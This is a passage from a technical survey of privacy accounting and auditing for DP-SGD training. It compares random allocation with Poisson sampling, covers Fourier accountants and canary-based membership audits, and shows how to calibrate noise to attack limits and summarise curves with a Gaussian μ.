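Random allocation uses each record in k steps chosen at random from t, independently of all other records. For k = 1, it is also called balls-and-bins sampling. Each record still appears a fixed number of times, but batch sizes vary a little. Because the records are placed independently, the method avoids the leak through the other records, and the simulation argument for Poisson sampling works again. For k = 1, the distributions that Ertan and van Dijk test form a dominating pair, and their limit on σ applies here too.

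Let x₁, …, x_t be the attacker's noisy numbers, in units of C, and let r_i = e^((2x_i − 1)/(2σ²)) be the likelihood ratio for a record known to be in step i. For k = 1 the record is in exactly one step, with probability 1/t for each. These possibilities exclude one another, so their probabilities add, and the likelihood ratio of the whole pass is

Q/P = (r₁ + … + r_t)/t.

Under Poisson sampling with q = 1/t, the steps are independent and the ratio is a product,

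Q/P = (1 − q + q r₁) × … × (1 − q + q r_t).

An ordinary Fourier accountant computes the sum of privacy losses that comes from taking the logarithm of a product, but the logarithm of an average doesn't split into such a sum. For example, if σ = 1 and three steps output 0.5, 2.5 and −0.5, the ratios are 1, 7.39 and 0.37. Their average is 2.92, so the total privacy loss is ln 2.92 = 1.07, while the Poisson formula gives 0.90.

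Multiplying out the Poisson product and keeping only the terms with at most one factor of r_i − 1 gives exactly the average. The two methods therefore have nearly the same curve when q is small and each step reveals little. For one pass of 10,000 steps with σ = 0.5, they compare with the alternatives as follows:

| How the program forms batches | Highest true positive rate at 10% false positives |
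|---|---|
| Poisson sampling, q = 1/10,000 | at most 12% |
| Random allocation, k = 1 | between 11% and 12% |
| Shuffling | between 44% and 76% |
| Fixed order | 76% |

A program that makes several passes should draw a new allocation for each, but some versions of the scheme keep the same batches throughout, including the one defined in *Sampling-Free Privacy Accounting for Matrix Mechanisms under Random Allocation* (Schuchardt and Kalinin, 2026). If the noise is independent, an attacker can then average each batch's outputs over the E passes, so the E passes are equivalent to one pass with noise multiplier σ/√E. With σ = 1 and 10,000 batches, 25 passes are equivalent to one pass with σ = 0.2. The test on the largest value then has a true positive rate of about 79% at a false positive rate of 10%. With a new allocation in each pass, the central limit formula gives a true positive rate of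 about 11%.

### A Fourier accountant for likelihood ratios

The first accountants for random allocation estimated δ by simulation. Schuchardt and Kalinin note that the number of samples grows in proportion to 1/δ and that the resulting guarantee holds only with high probability. A numerical accountant has to find the distribution of a sum of likelihood ratios. These ratios range over many powers of ten, so an evenly spaced grid fine enough for the small ones would need far too many points to cover the large ones. An earlier accountant by Feldman and Shenfeld used a geometric grid, in which each point is a constant multiple of the previous one. A Fourier transform can't add numbers on such a grid, so the accountant had to go through all pairs of points, and its running time grew with the square of the accuracy.

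Their 2026 accountant uses a grid that is even within each interval from one power of two to the next:

1. It places m evenly spaced points in each interval, so the spacing doubles from one interval to the next and is never more than 1/m of the value.
2. It puts the one-step ratio r, for an output drawn from P, on this grid. Values between grid points go partly to each neighbour, as in connecting the dots.
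3. It adds two independent copies of the ratio, then two copies of that sum, and so on, until it has the sum of t ratios. After each addition it puts the result back on the grid.
4. It divides by t and takes logarithms to get the total loss under P. Multiplying each probability by its likelihood ratio gives the distribution under Q.

The new idea is in the third operation. When the program adds two values from different intervals, the sum falls in the larger value's interval or the next one up, where the grid is at least as coarse as the larger value's. The program can therefore round the smaller value to the larger value's grid before adding. Because each coarse grid is contained in the finer ones, the final result is the same as if the program had rounded the exact sum. Both values then lie on one evenly spaced grid, so the program can do the addition with three short Fourier transforms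 per interval.

All the ratios are positive, so adding them doesn't magnify relative errors. The error grows only with the number of rounding stages, which is at most ⌈log₂ t⌉ + 1. For t = 1,000 and a permitted error of 0.01 in ε, 1,100 points per interval are enough. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the running time is proportional to the accuracy instead of its square.

Feldman and Shenfeld tested the accountant on a form of DP-SGD in which each user sends only some blocks of the gradient to reduce communication. In one setting, the analysis composes a 32-step allocation 8,192 times and then composes the result over thousands of training updates. Small errors add up, so the first calculation has to be very accurate. The new accountant took 0.012 seconds for that calculation and 0.06 seconds for the whole analysis, which took the older program about an hour. At δ = 10⁻⁶, the bound on ε fell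 from 0.985 to 0.92 for the same noise. The tighter bound doesn't make the run more private, but it lets an engineer reach a target of ε = 1 with slightly less noise. The new accountant allowed less noise in 35 of 40 settings and never required more.

The output is a list of privacy losses with their probabilities, so the trade-off curve follows from it just as for Poisson sampling. For several passes with fresh allocations, a standard Fourier accountant can compose the lists. An allocation with k above 1 reduces to a composition of k allocations, each over about t/k steps. The method requires noise that is independent across steps. Some training methods correlate the noise to improve accuracy, and then the likelihood ratio no longer splits into one term per step. Schuchardt and Kalinin cover that case with Rényi bounds and add a second method for small ε.

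### Closed-form curves

Formulas can show more directly how much noise a run needs. van Dijk and Ertan (2026), in *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation*, prove a lower curve for one pass with k = 1. With μ = √((e^(1/σ²) − 1)/(T − 1)), it is f(α) ≥ 1 − α − δ, where δ is approximately

μ · [2B e^(1/σ²) (1 + 4e^(−3/σ²))/(1 − e^(−1/σ²))² + 1/√(2π)]

and B ≤ 0.4748 is the constant in the Berry–Esseen theorem. The full statement adds smaller terms and a second condition on δ. Together these force σ to be at least √(3/ln T).

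The earlier curve f_max bounds the same trade-off curve from above at any σ. It shows a serious loss of privacy when σ is below 1/√(2 ln T). For T = 10,000, this threshold is 0.233, and the lower curve applies only when σ is at least 0.571. Between those values, neither theorem determines whether the run is private.

The lower curve is also very loose. At σ = 1, it requires about 1.14 million steps to reach δ = 0.01. Van Dijk and Ertan compared it with exact values and found that the true δ is very close to μ/√(2π), which at σ = 1 is about a twentieth of what the formula gives. By that estimate, about 2,700 steps would be enough. The curve is a single line of slope −1, so it is uninformative at low false positive rates. With δ = 0.01, it allows a true positive rate of up to 1.1% at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

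Over E passes with fresh allocations, the explicit bound on the attacker's advantage grows in proportion to E. The correct growth is provably √E in the limit of many steps, but the proof gives no rate of convergence, so the result can't be used for a given run. The formulas give a rough idea of scale, but for a guarantee, the Fourier accountant is tighter and fast enough.

### Borrowing the Poisson curve

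The two methods give such similar results that one might use the Poisson accountant, with q = k/t, for random allocation. In *Privacy Amplification Without Independence*, Che and Xu (2026) work out when this is valid.

At one end, the Poisson curve understates the privacy loss of random allocation. Under Poisson sampling, a record stays out of every batch with probability (1 − q)^t, about 37% for one pass, so the ratio Q/P cannot fall below that value. Under random allocation, every record is used, so an output with no trace of a record is evidence that it was absent, and the ratio can come arbitrarily close to zero. Che and Xu prove that random allocation has a strictly higher δ(ε) than Poisson sampling for every ε up to t log(1 − q), which is about −1 for one pass. This affects the far right of the trade-off curve, where the attacker's false positive rate is close to 1.

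The difference may be tiny. With σ = 1 and 10,000 steps, Q/P has a standard deviation of 0.013 under P, and values below 0.37 are too rare to matter. But a dominating pair must also be valid at negative ε, so composing the Poisson pair over several passes gives no guarantee.

Che and Xu prove that, above some finite value of ε, random allocation is at least as private as Poisson sampling in the removal direction, which concerns detecting a present record. They only conjecture that the two privacy profiles cross just once. The proven result fits Feldman and Shenfeld's finding that random allocation usually has slightly better (ε, δ) guarantees than Poisson sampling.

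Rényi bounds for removal under Poisson sampling also hold for random allocation at every whole-number order from 2 up. At order 2 with k = 1, for example, the average of (Q/P)² under P is 1 + v/t for random allocation and the larger value (1 + v/t²)^t for Poisson sampling, where v = e^(1/σ²) − 1. Random allocation gives lower moments at these orders because a record that takes part in one step is less likely to take part in others. At orders below 3/2 the comparison reverses for large t, so a program can't reuse the Poisson values there.

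### Fixed-size batches and a replaced record

Another common method draws a fresh batch of exactly b distinct records at every step. Its guarantee usually covers replacing one record, so that both datasets have the same size. The record that differs is in the batch with probability q = b/N, and otherwise another record takes its place. Swapping that other record for the original shifts the clipped sum by one vector, and swapping it for the replacement shifts the sum by a second vector. Each vector can have length up to 2C, and so can their difference.

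For ε ≥ 0, the worst case has a full shift of 2C under Q and none under P. For ε < 0, P and Q swap roles. Accountants that keep the whole profile, which Bok calls lossless, need a pair that is valid at every ε, so they build an artificial pair that combines both worst cases. This amounts to making each step's curve symmetric before composing, which loosens the bound.

A Rényi accountant works at one order at a time and needs only the worst pair for that order. Bok proves that this pair consists of Gaussian mixtures in two dimensions. The two shifts and the origin form an isosceles triangle, in which one shift and the difference between the shifts both have length 2C. Finding the worst triangle requires searching over a single number. The Rényi accountant still loses accuracy when it converts its bounds to ε, but it starts from a less pessimistic pair. Bok reports tighter guarantees than those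 of the lossless accountants in various settings, but not all.

The limit of many steps with q√T fixed shows both outcomes. There the worst triangle is equilateral, and the Rényi bounds match those of a Gaussian curve with

μ = q√(2T(e^(4/σ²) − e^(2/σ²))).

The lossless bound approaches the larger μ that Dong and colleagues derived for symmetrised steps. In the table, q√T is chosen to make that value 1, and ε is for δ = 10⁻⁵ with a standard refined conversion:

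| σ | μ behind the Rényi bounds | ε from a lossless accountant | ε from the Rényi accountant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.86 | 4.38 | 3.95 |
| 20 | 0.96 | 4.38 | 4.53 |

With σ = 2 the better pair more than makes up for the conversion, and with σ = 20 it doesn't.

The Rényi accountant's trade-off curve isn't better everywhere, even where its ε is smaller. For σ = 2 and a 10% false positive rate, the Rényi curve from the intersection rule limits the true positive rate to about 41%, while the lossless curve limits it to 39%. At 0.1% false positives, the Rényi limit is 1.7% and the lossless limit is 1.8%. Both curves are valid, so at each false positive rate a user can take the higher trade-off curve, which gives the lower limit on true positives.

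### Dividing by the number of records

Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* that the standard analysis overstates privacy because it doesn't account for dividing the noisy sum by the expected batch size qN. They also consider programs that divide by the actual size of each batch. In one of their examples, an attacker with a false negative rate of 50% has a false positive rate below 20%, although the standard curve guarantees a rate above 40%.

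Whether they are right depends on where the divisor comes from. Dividing by a public constant is harmless, as van Dijk and Ertan note, because anyone could do it to the published sum. If the program takes N from the data, adding a record shrinks the noise in every coordinate by a factor of N/(N + 1). One coordinate reveals almost nothing about such a small change, but a model has millions of them. For n parameters and T steps, telling the two noise levels apart is about as hard as telling N(0, 1) from N(μ, 1) with

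μ ≈ √(2nT)/N.

With ten million parameters, 2,000 steps and 50,000 records, μ is about 4, so an attacker can identify the dataset's size almost with certainty. A larger σ doesn't help, because the attacker measures the noise itself. The divisor therefore matters in a long run of a large model, though Lebeda and colleagues' treatment of it as a small detail is fair for one step of a small model.

Wang and colleagues found that versions 0.14 to 1.4 of the Opacus library divide by qN, while the 1.5 versions divide by qN rounded down to a whole number. With rounding, adding or removing one record usually leaves the divisor the same, but when the divisor does change, it changes by a whole unit, and the noise changes by much more than it would without rounding. A program can avoid the problem by fixing the divisor before it reads the data. The standard curve also holds if the size of the dataset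 is public and the guarantee is for replacing a real record with a ghost record, since N is then the same in both datasets.

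## Whether attacks reach the computed curve

An accountant computes a lower bound on the true trade-off curve, so no attack on any record can achieve error rates below it. An actual attack gives an upper bound. Researchers measure the gap between the two bounds by auditing DP-SGD. They train with and without a chosen record, called a canary, and compare an attacker's error rates with the computed curve. If the rates lie close to the curve, better accounting could improve the guarantee very little. If they lie below it, the code or the analysis contains a mistake.

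### What an audit can prove

A basic audit works as follows:

1. Train many models on a dataset, and equally many on the same dataset plus the canary.
2. Reduce each result to one number, such as the final model's loss on the canary, and declare the canary present if the number passes a threshold.
3. Count the false positives and false negatives.
4. Replace the two observed rates with upper confidence limits ᾱ and β̄, usually by the Clopper–Pearson method for counts.

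The true curve then satisfies f(ᾱ) ≤ β̄ at the chosen confidence level. One attack on one pair of datasets is enough to show this, because the guarantee must hold for every attack and every pair.

Suppose an auditor trained 1,000 models of each kind and used the best possible attack on the CIFAR-10 run with μ = 1.57. At a false positive rate of 10%, the auditor would get about 100 false positives and 390 false negatives. The upper 97.5% confidence limits on the two error rates would be 12.0% and 42.1%. From these limits, the auditor could conclude only that ε is at least about 1.6 at δ = 10⁻⁵, although the true value is 7.45. The line for ε = 7.45 and δ = 10⁻⁵ touches the curve at a false positive rate of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, where the auditor would have to train about 60 million models to expect one false positive.

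A single point is far more informative if the auditor knows the shape of the curve. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, use this idea. For a Gaussian curve, the confidence limits imply

μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − ᾱ) − Φ⁻¹(β̄),

which is 1.37 in the example and corresponds to an ε of about 6.3. In their own test with Gaussian noise, 1,000 observations were enough for a tight estimate, while the method based on one (ε, δ) pair needed 100 million. When random batches make the curve non-Gaussian, they take its shape from an accountant, using a grid of lines. (The printed algorithm takes the lowest line at each α, but it should take the highest.)

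### A close match when the attacker sees every step

An audit in 2021 had already matched the computed ε, but only by training thousands of times on an empty dataset plus one record. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the audit's ε was below 1, while the accountant's was 8. Nasr and colleagues were the first to come close to the computed ε on ordinary data.

The strongest attacker tested sees the noisy gradient at every step and may insert a gradient of its own, called a canary. The best canary was a vector of length C with a single nonzero coordinate. The attacker's score is the dot product of the noisy gradient sum with this vector. Divided by C², the score approximately follows N(0, σ²) without the canary and N(1, σ²) with it, because other records contribute little along one coordinate. Every step yields a score, so two training runs provide thousands of observations. These give a privacy bound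 for one step, which an accountant converts into a bound for the whole run.

They trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 2,500 steps with batches of 4,096, which gave 79% accuracy at ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Their lower bounds on ε, at a 95% level, were:

| Computed ε | One (ε, δ) pair, Clopper–Pearson | Trade-off curve, Clopper–Pearson | Trade-off curve, Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
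| 4 | 1.37 | 3.40 | 3.73 |
| 8 | 3.63 | 5.80 | 7.09 |
| 16 | 5.25 | 11.14 | 13.95 |

If we treat the curve as Gaussian, a computed ε of 8 allows a true positive rate of up to 65% at 10% false positives. In the two audits that use the curve, the lower bounds on the achievable rate are 50% and 59%. The bounds were similar for a smaller network, for shopping records and for images made of random pixels, so the match doesn't depend on a contrived dataset.

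The audit tests less of the calculation than a reader might infer from these figures. In most experiments the canary was included in every step, so the scores mainly measure whether the program adds the right amount of noise. An accountant still calculates the effects of random batches and composition. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that a program with biased batch sampling would probably pass the audit. They also chose the attack's threshold using the same observations they used for the bound, a practice they call "technically not valid" but common.

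When they did include the canary at random, with probability 1/4 and σ² = 0.3, the attack fell short of the computed curve, mostly at high false positive rates. Some shortfall is unavoidable there because the computed curve covers both directions and the attack only tests for a record's presence. At a 50% false positive rate, the one-step formula limits such an attack to a true positive rate of 62%, while the symmetrised curve allows 66%.

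The method works well as a test for bugs. Nasr and colleagues planted errors in a program whose claimed ε was 1.27 for one step. When the program clipped the averaged gradient instead of each record's gradient, their audit gave an ε above 35, while the older methods gave less than 10. When the program added too little noise, their audit detected the error at a true ε of 1.57, while the older methods still missed it at 2.17.

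Later audits need only one run, with many canaries planted in it. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) applies this approach to DP-SGD with Poisson sampling and an attacker who sees every step. Its lower bounds reach 63% to 84% of the computed ε.

An audit can also contradict the computed guarantee. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* reports that audits of four DP-SGD implementations, including the one in Opacus, measured more leakage than the standard analysis allows. It attributes the excess to a mismatch between the code and the mechanism that the accountant analyses, so the result is not evidence of an arithmetic error in the accountant.

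### Estimating the curve without knowing its shape

Askin, Dette and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose f-DP Estimation and Auditing in a Black-Box Setting*, estimate the whole curve from outputs alone. Their method needs neither an accountant nor a formula:

1. Run the mechanism n times on each of two neighbouring datasets.
2. Estimate the two output densities with kernel density estimation, which produces a smoothed histogram.
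3. Declare the record present when the ratio of the estimated densities exceeds a threshold plus a small random amount.
4. Compute both error rates of this test by integration, and repeat for 1,000 thresholds to trace the curve.

The random amount replaces the coin toss that the best test makes when the likelihood ratio equals the threshold. Estimating the densities removes exact ties, so the program could not use them to decide when to toss the coin.

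The estimate provably converges to the true curve at every α simultaneously if the densities are continuous, ties have positive probability at only finitely many thresholds, and the density estimates converge uniformly. The user must choose the two datasets, so the result is the curve for that pair, which may not be the worst one.

A second procedure tests a claimed curve. It uses the estimate to find the threshold where the claim looks most wrong, then estimates the two error rates there with a nearest-neighbour classifier and fresh samples. It reports a violation only if a whole confidence square around the two rates lies below the claimed curve. The guarantee against false alarms holds in the limit of many samples. The guarantee that it will eventually detect a violation also requires the true curve to be strictly convex. (The printed theorem has the inequalities between the true and claimed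 curves reversed, but the surrounding text makes the meaning clear.)

Askin and colleagues use a tiny DP-SGD example with one parameter, ten records and ten steps, each using five records. Its exact curve is known. With 1,000 samples, the estimates were fairly close to that curve in all 1,000 repetitions, and with 100,000 samples the error was barely visible. Computing a curve from 100,000 samples took about a minute on a personal computer.

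Testing a claim was much harder. When they claimed the curve for five steps but the program took ten, the procedure needed 100 million samples to detect the mismatch. It needed so many because the square shrinks slowly as samples are added. By their formula, for a single output number and 95% confidence, the square extends about 0.07 in each direction with a million samples and 0.007 with 100 million.

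Each sample requires a complete training run, so this is infeasible for a large network. The confidence square also grows exponentially with the number of output coordinates. An auditor could reduce each trained model to one number, such as its loss on the canary, but the estimate would describe the curve for that number, and the curve for the full model may be lower.

### An attacker who sees only the final model

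The computed curve applies to an attacker who sees every intermediate model, but many developers publish only the last one. Even if the curve is exact for that attacker, it can overstate the risk from a more realistic attacker who sees only the published model.

In Askin and colleagues' small example, the exact formula gives a true positive rate of about 52% at 10% false positives for an attacker who sees only the final parameter. An attacker who saw all ten steps could reach 61% by adding up the noisy gradients, and the best test would do at least as well. Hiding the earlier steps helps here because each update shrinks the contribution of all previous ones by 20%.

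For neural networks, the measured gap is wider. Nasr and colleagues trained 1,000 models with a blank or mislabelled canary image and 1,000 without it, and let the attacker see only the final models. When the computed ε was 8, their best lower bound on ε for CIFAR-10 was about 1.6. On a Gaussian curve, that bound corresponds to a true positive rate of 19% at 10% false positives, compared with 65% on the computed curve. For random images, they found no useful bound.

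Much of the earlier gap came from a weak attack, and a better one narrows it. The guarantee holds for any initial model, so Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, chose initial parameters that make the canary easy to detect. With a computed ε of 10, they obtained an empirical ε of 6.48 on the full MNIST dataset and 4.96 on CIFAR-10. With only 1,000 training records, these values rose to 7.21 and 6.95.

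Without further assumptions, a better analysis cannot raise the curve for everyone who publishes only the final model. *It's Our Loss* (2024) constructs a loss function for which the standard analysis is tight even when the attacker sees only the final model. *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024) finds that hiding intermediate models gives no extra privacy if the attacker can insert a crafted gradient at every step. With less frequent insertions, the attack matches the computed bound only for large batches and an adversarially chosen loss. A higher curve may therefore hold for ordinary training, but proving it would require restricting the loss function or the attacker's gradients.

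### Provable and auditable privacy

In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) examine the gap for an attacker who plants an input (the canary) and sees only the final model. For each audit, they trained 200 models with the canary and 200 without it, using Poisson sampling for 100 passes. The audits covered MNIST, CIFAR-10 and shopping records, with computed values of ε from 2 to 10.

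They show first how much the reported gap depends on statistical shortcuts. Many audits choose the threshold on the models they then evaluate, and many assume a Gaussian curve. Modi and colleagues prove that the Gaussian assumption can fail with random batches, and also when the attacker can't see intermediate outputs. For plain DP-SGD on MNIST with a computed ε of 10, their lower bounds were:

| Assumption about the curve | Threshold chosen on the same models | Threshold chosen on separate models |
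|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 3.71 | 0.77 to 2.71 |
| None | 1.07 | 0.07 to 0.67 |

The ranges come from different ways of dividing the models between the two tasks. Only the lower right cell is a formally valid bound. For a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, the valid bounds were between 0 and 0.12. These values are low partly because of the number of models. With 200 of each kind, even an error-free attack could give a lower bound on ε of only about 4 without assuming a shape.

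Their main contribution is a filter that makes canaries harder to detect. In each pass over the data, it permanently drops the few records in each class with the most extreme gradients. A record's score depends on the other records only through the private model, so two neighbouring datasets still differ by at most one record after filtering, and the computed guarantee stays the same. If the filter drops the canary, it may keep an ordinary record that it would have dropped had the canary been absent, and that record can still influence the model.

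On MNIST, the filter reduced the bound from 3.71 to zero and lowered test accuracy by less than one percentage point. Modi and colleagues also looked for leakage about the other training records in 1,000 models and found much less than the canary had shown without the filter. But they defeated the filter with a stronger attack, which inserts 1,100 gradients in two groups that normally cancel each other out. The filter removed one group and exposed the other, and the audited ε for the whole set rose from 4.43 to 27.26. An audit result near zero may therefore mean only that the auditor used an attack that didn't expose the leakage.

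Modi and colleagues name several possible reasons for the gap: losses in converting between privacy definitions, an analysis that assumes the attacker sees every intermediate model, and an incomplete set of attacks. Their experiments don't measure how much each contributes. Conversion is unlikely to explain most of the gap, because better accounting lowered ε for the CIFAR-10 run of De and colleagues only from 8 to about 7.45. For the filtered models, Modi and colleagues leave open whether the true privacy is better than the computed guarantee or the attacks are too weak.

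## Setting the noise and reporting privacy from the curve

After choosing q and T, an engineer still has to choose σ. Engineers usually do this by setting a target ε at a small δ, even when their real aim is to limit an attack. With the trade-off curve, they can choose σ to limit the attack directly, which often requires much less noise. They can then report the same curve in the finished model's privacy statement, as a table or a single fitted number.

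### From an attack limit to a noise level

Suppose that at a false positive rate of α*, no attack may have a false negative rate below β*. Kulynych and colleagues choose the smallest σ for which the run's curve satisfies

f(α*) ≥ β*.

The curve never increases, so this condition also guarantees β* at every false positive rate below α*. More noise raises the curve, which allows a binary search:

1. Start with one σ that violates the limit and a larger one that meets it.
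2. Compute the symmetrised f(α*) for the σ halfway between them.
3. Replace the upper σ if the midpoint meets the limit and the lower one if it doesn't.
4. Repeat until the two values nearly agree, and use the upper one.

This takes about a minute for 10,000 steps on an ordinary desktop computer. The search uses only q, T and σ, so it doesn't consume any of the privacy budget.

Other limits reduce to the same condition. Capping an attacker's accuracy at a means setting β* = 2 − α* − 2a. Capping precision (the share of "present" verdicts that are correct) at p means setting β* = 1 − α*p/(1 − p). For example, a precision limit of 80% at a false positive rate of 1% allows a true positive rate of up to 4%. Both formulas assume that the record is present half the time. The paper's appendix misprints both.

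The standard procedure fixes δ, finds the largest ε whose two-line curve meets the attack limit, and then finds the smallest σ that satisfies that (ε, δ) pair. For example, the limit might be a true positive rate of at most 50% at a 10% false positive rate, with q and T taken from the CIFAR-10 run. With δ = 10⁻⁵, the largest allowed ε is about 1.61 (e^ε = 5). By the central limit formula, which is accurate for this run, that requires a σ of about 35. Calibrating σ directly to the attack limit allows μ = 1.28, which requires a σ of only about 11.5.

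The noisier run is more private, since its attacker can reach only 19%. But the engineer asked for 50% and would unknowingly give up accuracy to get 19%. The loss can be large. De and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks reached 56.8% accuracy with σ = 40 and 906 steps, compared with 81.4% with σ = 9.4 and 2,000 steps.

### Savings in experiments

Kulynych and colleagues first compared the two procedures in simulation, with q = 0.001, T = 10,000 and δ = 10⁻⁵. For false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10% and limits on the true positive rate between 10% and 50%, direct calibration cut σ by up to half. The reduction is smaller than in the CIFAR-10 example because small batches need less noise. Once σ is below 1, the factor e^(1/σ²) makes privacy worsen quickly as σ falls, which leaves less room to lower σ.

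They then fine-tuned the small version of the language model GPT-2 to label sentences as positive or negative, using the SST-2 dataset. They made three passes over the 67,348 training sentences, with an expected batch size of 256. They trained models at five noise levels, with σ from 0.57 to 0.75, and computed two limits on the attacker's true positive rate for each model, one from the (ε, δ) pair at δ = 10⁻⁵ and one from the full curve. For the same stated limit, the full curve allowed a model up to 18.3 percentage points more accurate than the pair did.

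That figure is the largest gap at any of the settings, and it comes from one random seed and 872 test sentences. The direction of the result doesn't depend on the seed, because setting the noise from the full curve never requires more of it than setting it from one point on the curve. The accuracy gained from adding less noise will vary from task to task.

A second experiment trained a convolutional network on precomputed features of CIFAR-10 images, with q ≈ 0.16 and σ between 4 and 10. Direct calibration again gave higher accuracy at the same stated risk for all three false positive rates. In a simpler test, the data released was a histogram of education levels from US census data. With α* = 0.1 and β* = 0.75, direct calibration reduced the average error from about three miscounted people to one.

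### The trouble with calibrating to advantage

An engineer could also set a limit η* on the attack advantage, which is the largest difference between the true and false positive rates, and choose the smallest σ with δ(0) ≤ η*. In the same simulated setting, this reduced σ by a factor of up to 3.5 compared with the standard method. Kulynych and colleagues warn against this approach because advantage is a poor measure of the risk from attacks with very few false positives.

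Three mechanisms that all satisfy an advantage limit of 50% show how much it leaves open:

| Guarantee | Highest true positive rate at 10% false positives | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pair for this limit (ε = log 3, δ = 10⁻⁵) | 30% | 3% | 0.3% |
| Gaussian noise with advantage 50% (μ = 1.35) | 53% | 16% | 4% |
| Worst mechanism with advantage 50% | 60% | 51% | 50% |

Half the time, the worst mechanism reveals whether the record is present, and otherwise its output says nothing about the record. DP-SGD behaves much more like the second row, so the danger is real but smaller than in the third row.

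Kulynych and colleagues present a limit at a chosen false positive rate α* as the safer option. This is true if α* is low enough, but the problem remains because less noise lowers the whole curve. In the CIFAR-10 example, reducing σ from 35 to 11.5 raises the attacker's true positive rate at 0.1% false positives from 0.4% to 3.5%. Someone who cares about false positive rates that low should set a limit there. An engineer with several limits can find the σ each one requires and use the largest. Which values of α* and β* would satisfy data protection law is an open question.

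### One number for a whole curve

A curve is awkward to put in an abstract or a regulation, so Gomez and colleagues propose summarising it by the smallest μ for which G_μ lies on or below the computed curve everywhere. The asymptotic μ from the central limit theorem is a different quantity and can overstate privacy.

The fit takes almost no work. G_μ(α) is at most β exactly when μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β). A computed curve consists of straight segments, and a convex function that is below both ends of a segment is below all of it. It is therefore enough to check the corners (α_i, β_i):

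μ = max over i of [Φ⁻¹(1 − α_i) − Φ⁻¹(β_i)].

Once a reader knows μ, every point of the Gaussian curve follows:

| μ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Attack advantage | Highest true positive rate at 0.1% false positives | At 1% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 0.5% | 3.4% | 22% |
| 1 | 4.4 | 38% | 1.8% | 9.2% | 39% |
| 1.5 | 7 | 55% | 5.6% | 20% | 59% |
| 2 | 10 | 68% | 14% | 37% | 76% |

To measure what the summary loses, Gomez and colleagues use the regret Δ. This is the smallest κ ≥ 0 such that

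f(α + κ) − κ ≤ G_μ(α) for every α.

This is the same shift, left and down, that came to 0.208 for the CIFAR-10 run's Rényi profile. Regret can also be described in terms of an attacker who knows the probability that the record is absent and makes as few errors as possible overall. Δ is the largest amount, over all values of that probability, by which the summary understates this attacker's error rate. It is not a failure probability, which is how people often interpret δ.

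When presence and absence are equally likely, the attacker's lowest error rate is (1 − η)/2, where η is the advantage. The error rates under the two curves differ by at most Δ, so the advantages differ by at most 2Δ. Gomez and colleagues recommend μ as an essentially complete description when Δ is below 0.01, so μ overstates the advantage by at most two percentage points. That tolerance is loose at low false positive rates, where one percentage point can be several times the true positive rate.

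The CIFAR-10 run has a μ of 1.57 and a reported regret of about 0.001, so the summary overstates the advantage by at most 0.2 percentage points.

### Why the same paper also says 1.3

A table elsewhere in the paper converts De and colleagues' results from ε to μ. It gives μ = 0.21, 0.39, 0.72 and 1.3 for ε = 1, 2, 4 and 8. This run is in the ε = 8 column.

The likely cause is that the table's values were computed with all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, including the 10,000 test images, although De and colleagues trained on only 50,000. Putting q = 16,384/60,000 into the central limit formula, with the published σ and T for each run, gives 0.21, 0.39, 0.72 and 1.30, which match all four columns. With the correct q = 16,384/50,000, the values are about 0.25, 0.46, 0.86 and 1.57, so the figure of 1.57 is right. At a false positive rate of 10%, μ = 1.3 would limit an attacker to a true positive rate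 of 51%, when 61% is possible.

The table also assigns the same four values to runs on ImageNet and other datasets, even though those runs used different sampling rates and in some cases a different δ. A reader should recompute μ for those runs before comparing them.

### Where the Gaussian fit breaks down

Gomez and colleagues give a rule of thumb that DP-SGD with σ ≥ 2 and T ≥ 400 has a regret below 0.01. The rule assumes Poisson sampling, and they base it on computations with 400, 1,000 and 2,000 steps over a range of sampling rates.

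Even where the rule holds, the fit does not cover the extreme tail. With probability q^T, the record is in every batch, and the attacker then has to distinguish two normal distributions √T/σ standard deviations apart. However small q^T is, this case dominates the trade-off curve once the false positive rate α is small enough. The smallest μ that is valid at every α is therefore √T/σ, the value without any sampling, which is 4.76 for the CIFAR-10 run. The value 1.57 is correct down to the false positive rates that the accountant resolves, and no real attack operates below those. A careful report would still give the smallest α that the fit covered.

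The tail matters much more when σ is small. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-billion-parameter language model that Google trained from scratch with DP-SGD. Training used σ = 0.614, T = 100,000 and an expected batch size of 517,989, for a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 at δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. This run has far more steps than the rule requires but less than a third of the noise it requires.

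The report on the model doesn't give q, but we can estimate it. The training data contained 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in sequences of 1,024. If training used each token once, there were about 12.7 billion sequences and q was about 4 × 10⁻⁵. For that q, the standard deviation of Q/P under P is about 0.047. The attack advantage is at most half of this, or about 2.3%.

A Gaussian curve consistent with the published pair needs μ of at least 0.33, assuming that the true ε is close to 2.0. Its advantage is 13%. Since the two advantages differ by at most 2Δ, the regret is at least about 0.05, five times the recommended limit. The three descriptions of the run differ widely:

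| Description of VaultGemma's privacy | Highest true positive rate at 10% false positives |
|---|---|
| The published (ε, δ) pair alone | 74% |
| Gaussian summary with μ = 0.33 | 17% |
| Limit from the estimated q, with σ and T | about 11.4% |

These figures are rough, but a somewhat larger q would not change the conclusion. A single μ has to cover rare events in which one step exposes a sequence, so it exaggerates the risk from ordinary attacks. At this false positive rate, μ is still far more informative than the pair.

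Kulynych and colleagues' GPT-2 models also fall outside the rule. For the least noisy model (σ = 0.57, ε ≈ 3.95), the same calculation gives a regret of at least about 0.047. This does not affect their calibration method, which takes f(α*) from the computed curve without fitting a Gaussian.

### Mechanisms with no useful μ

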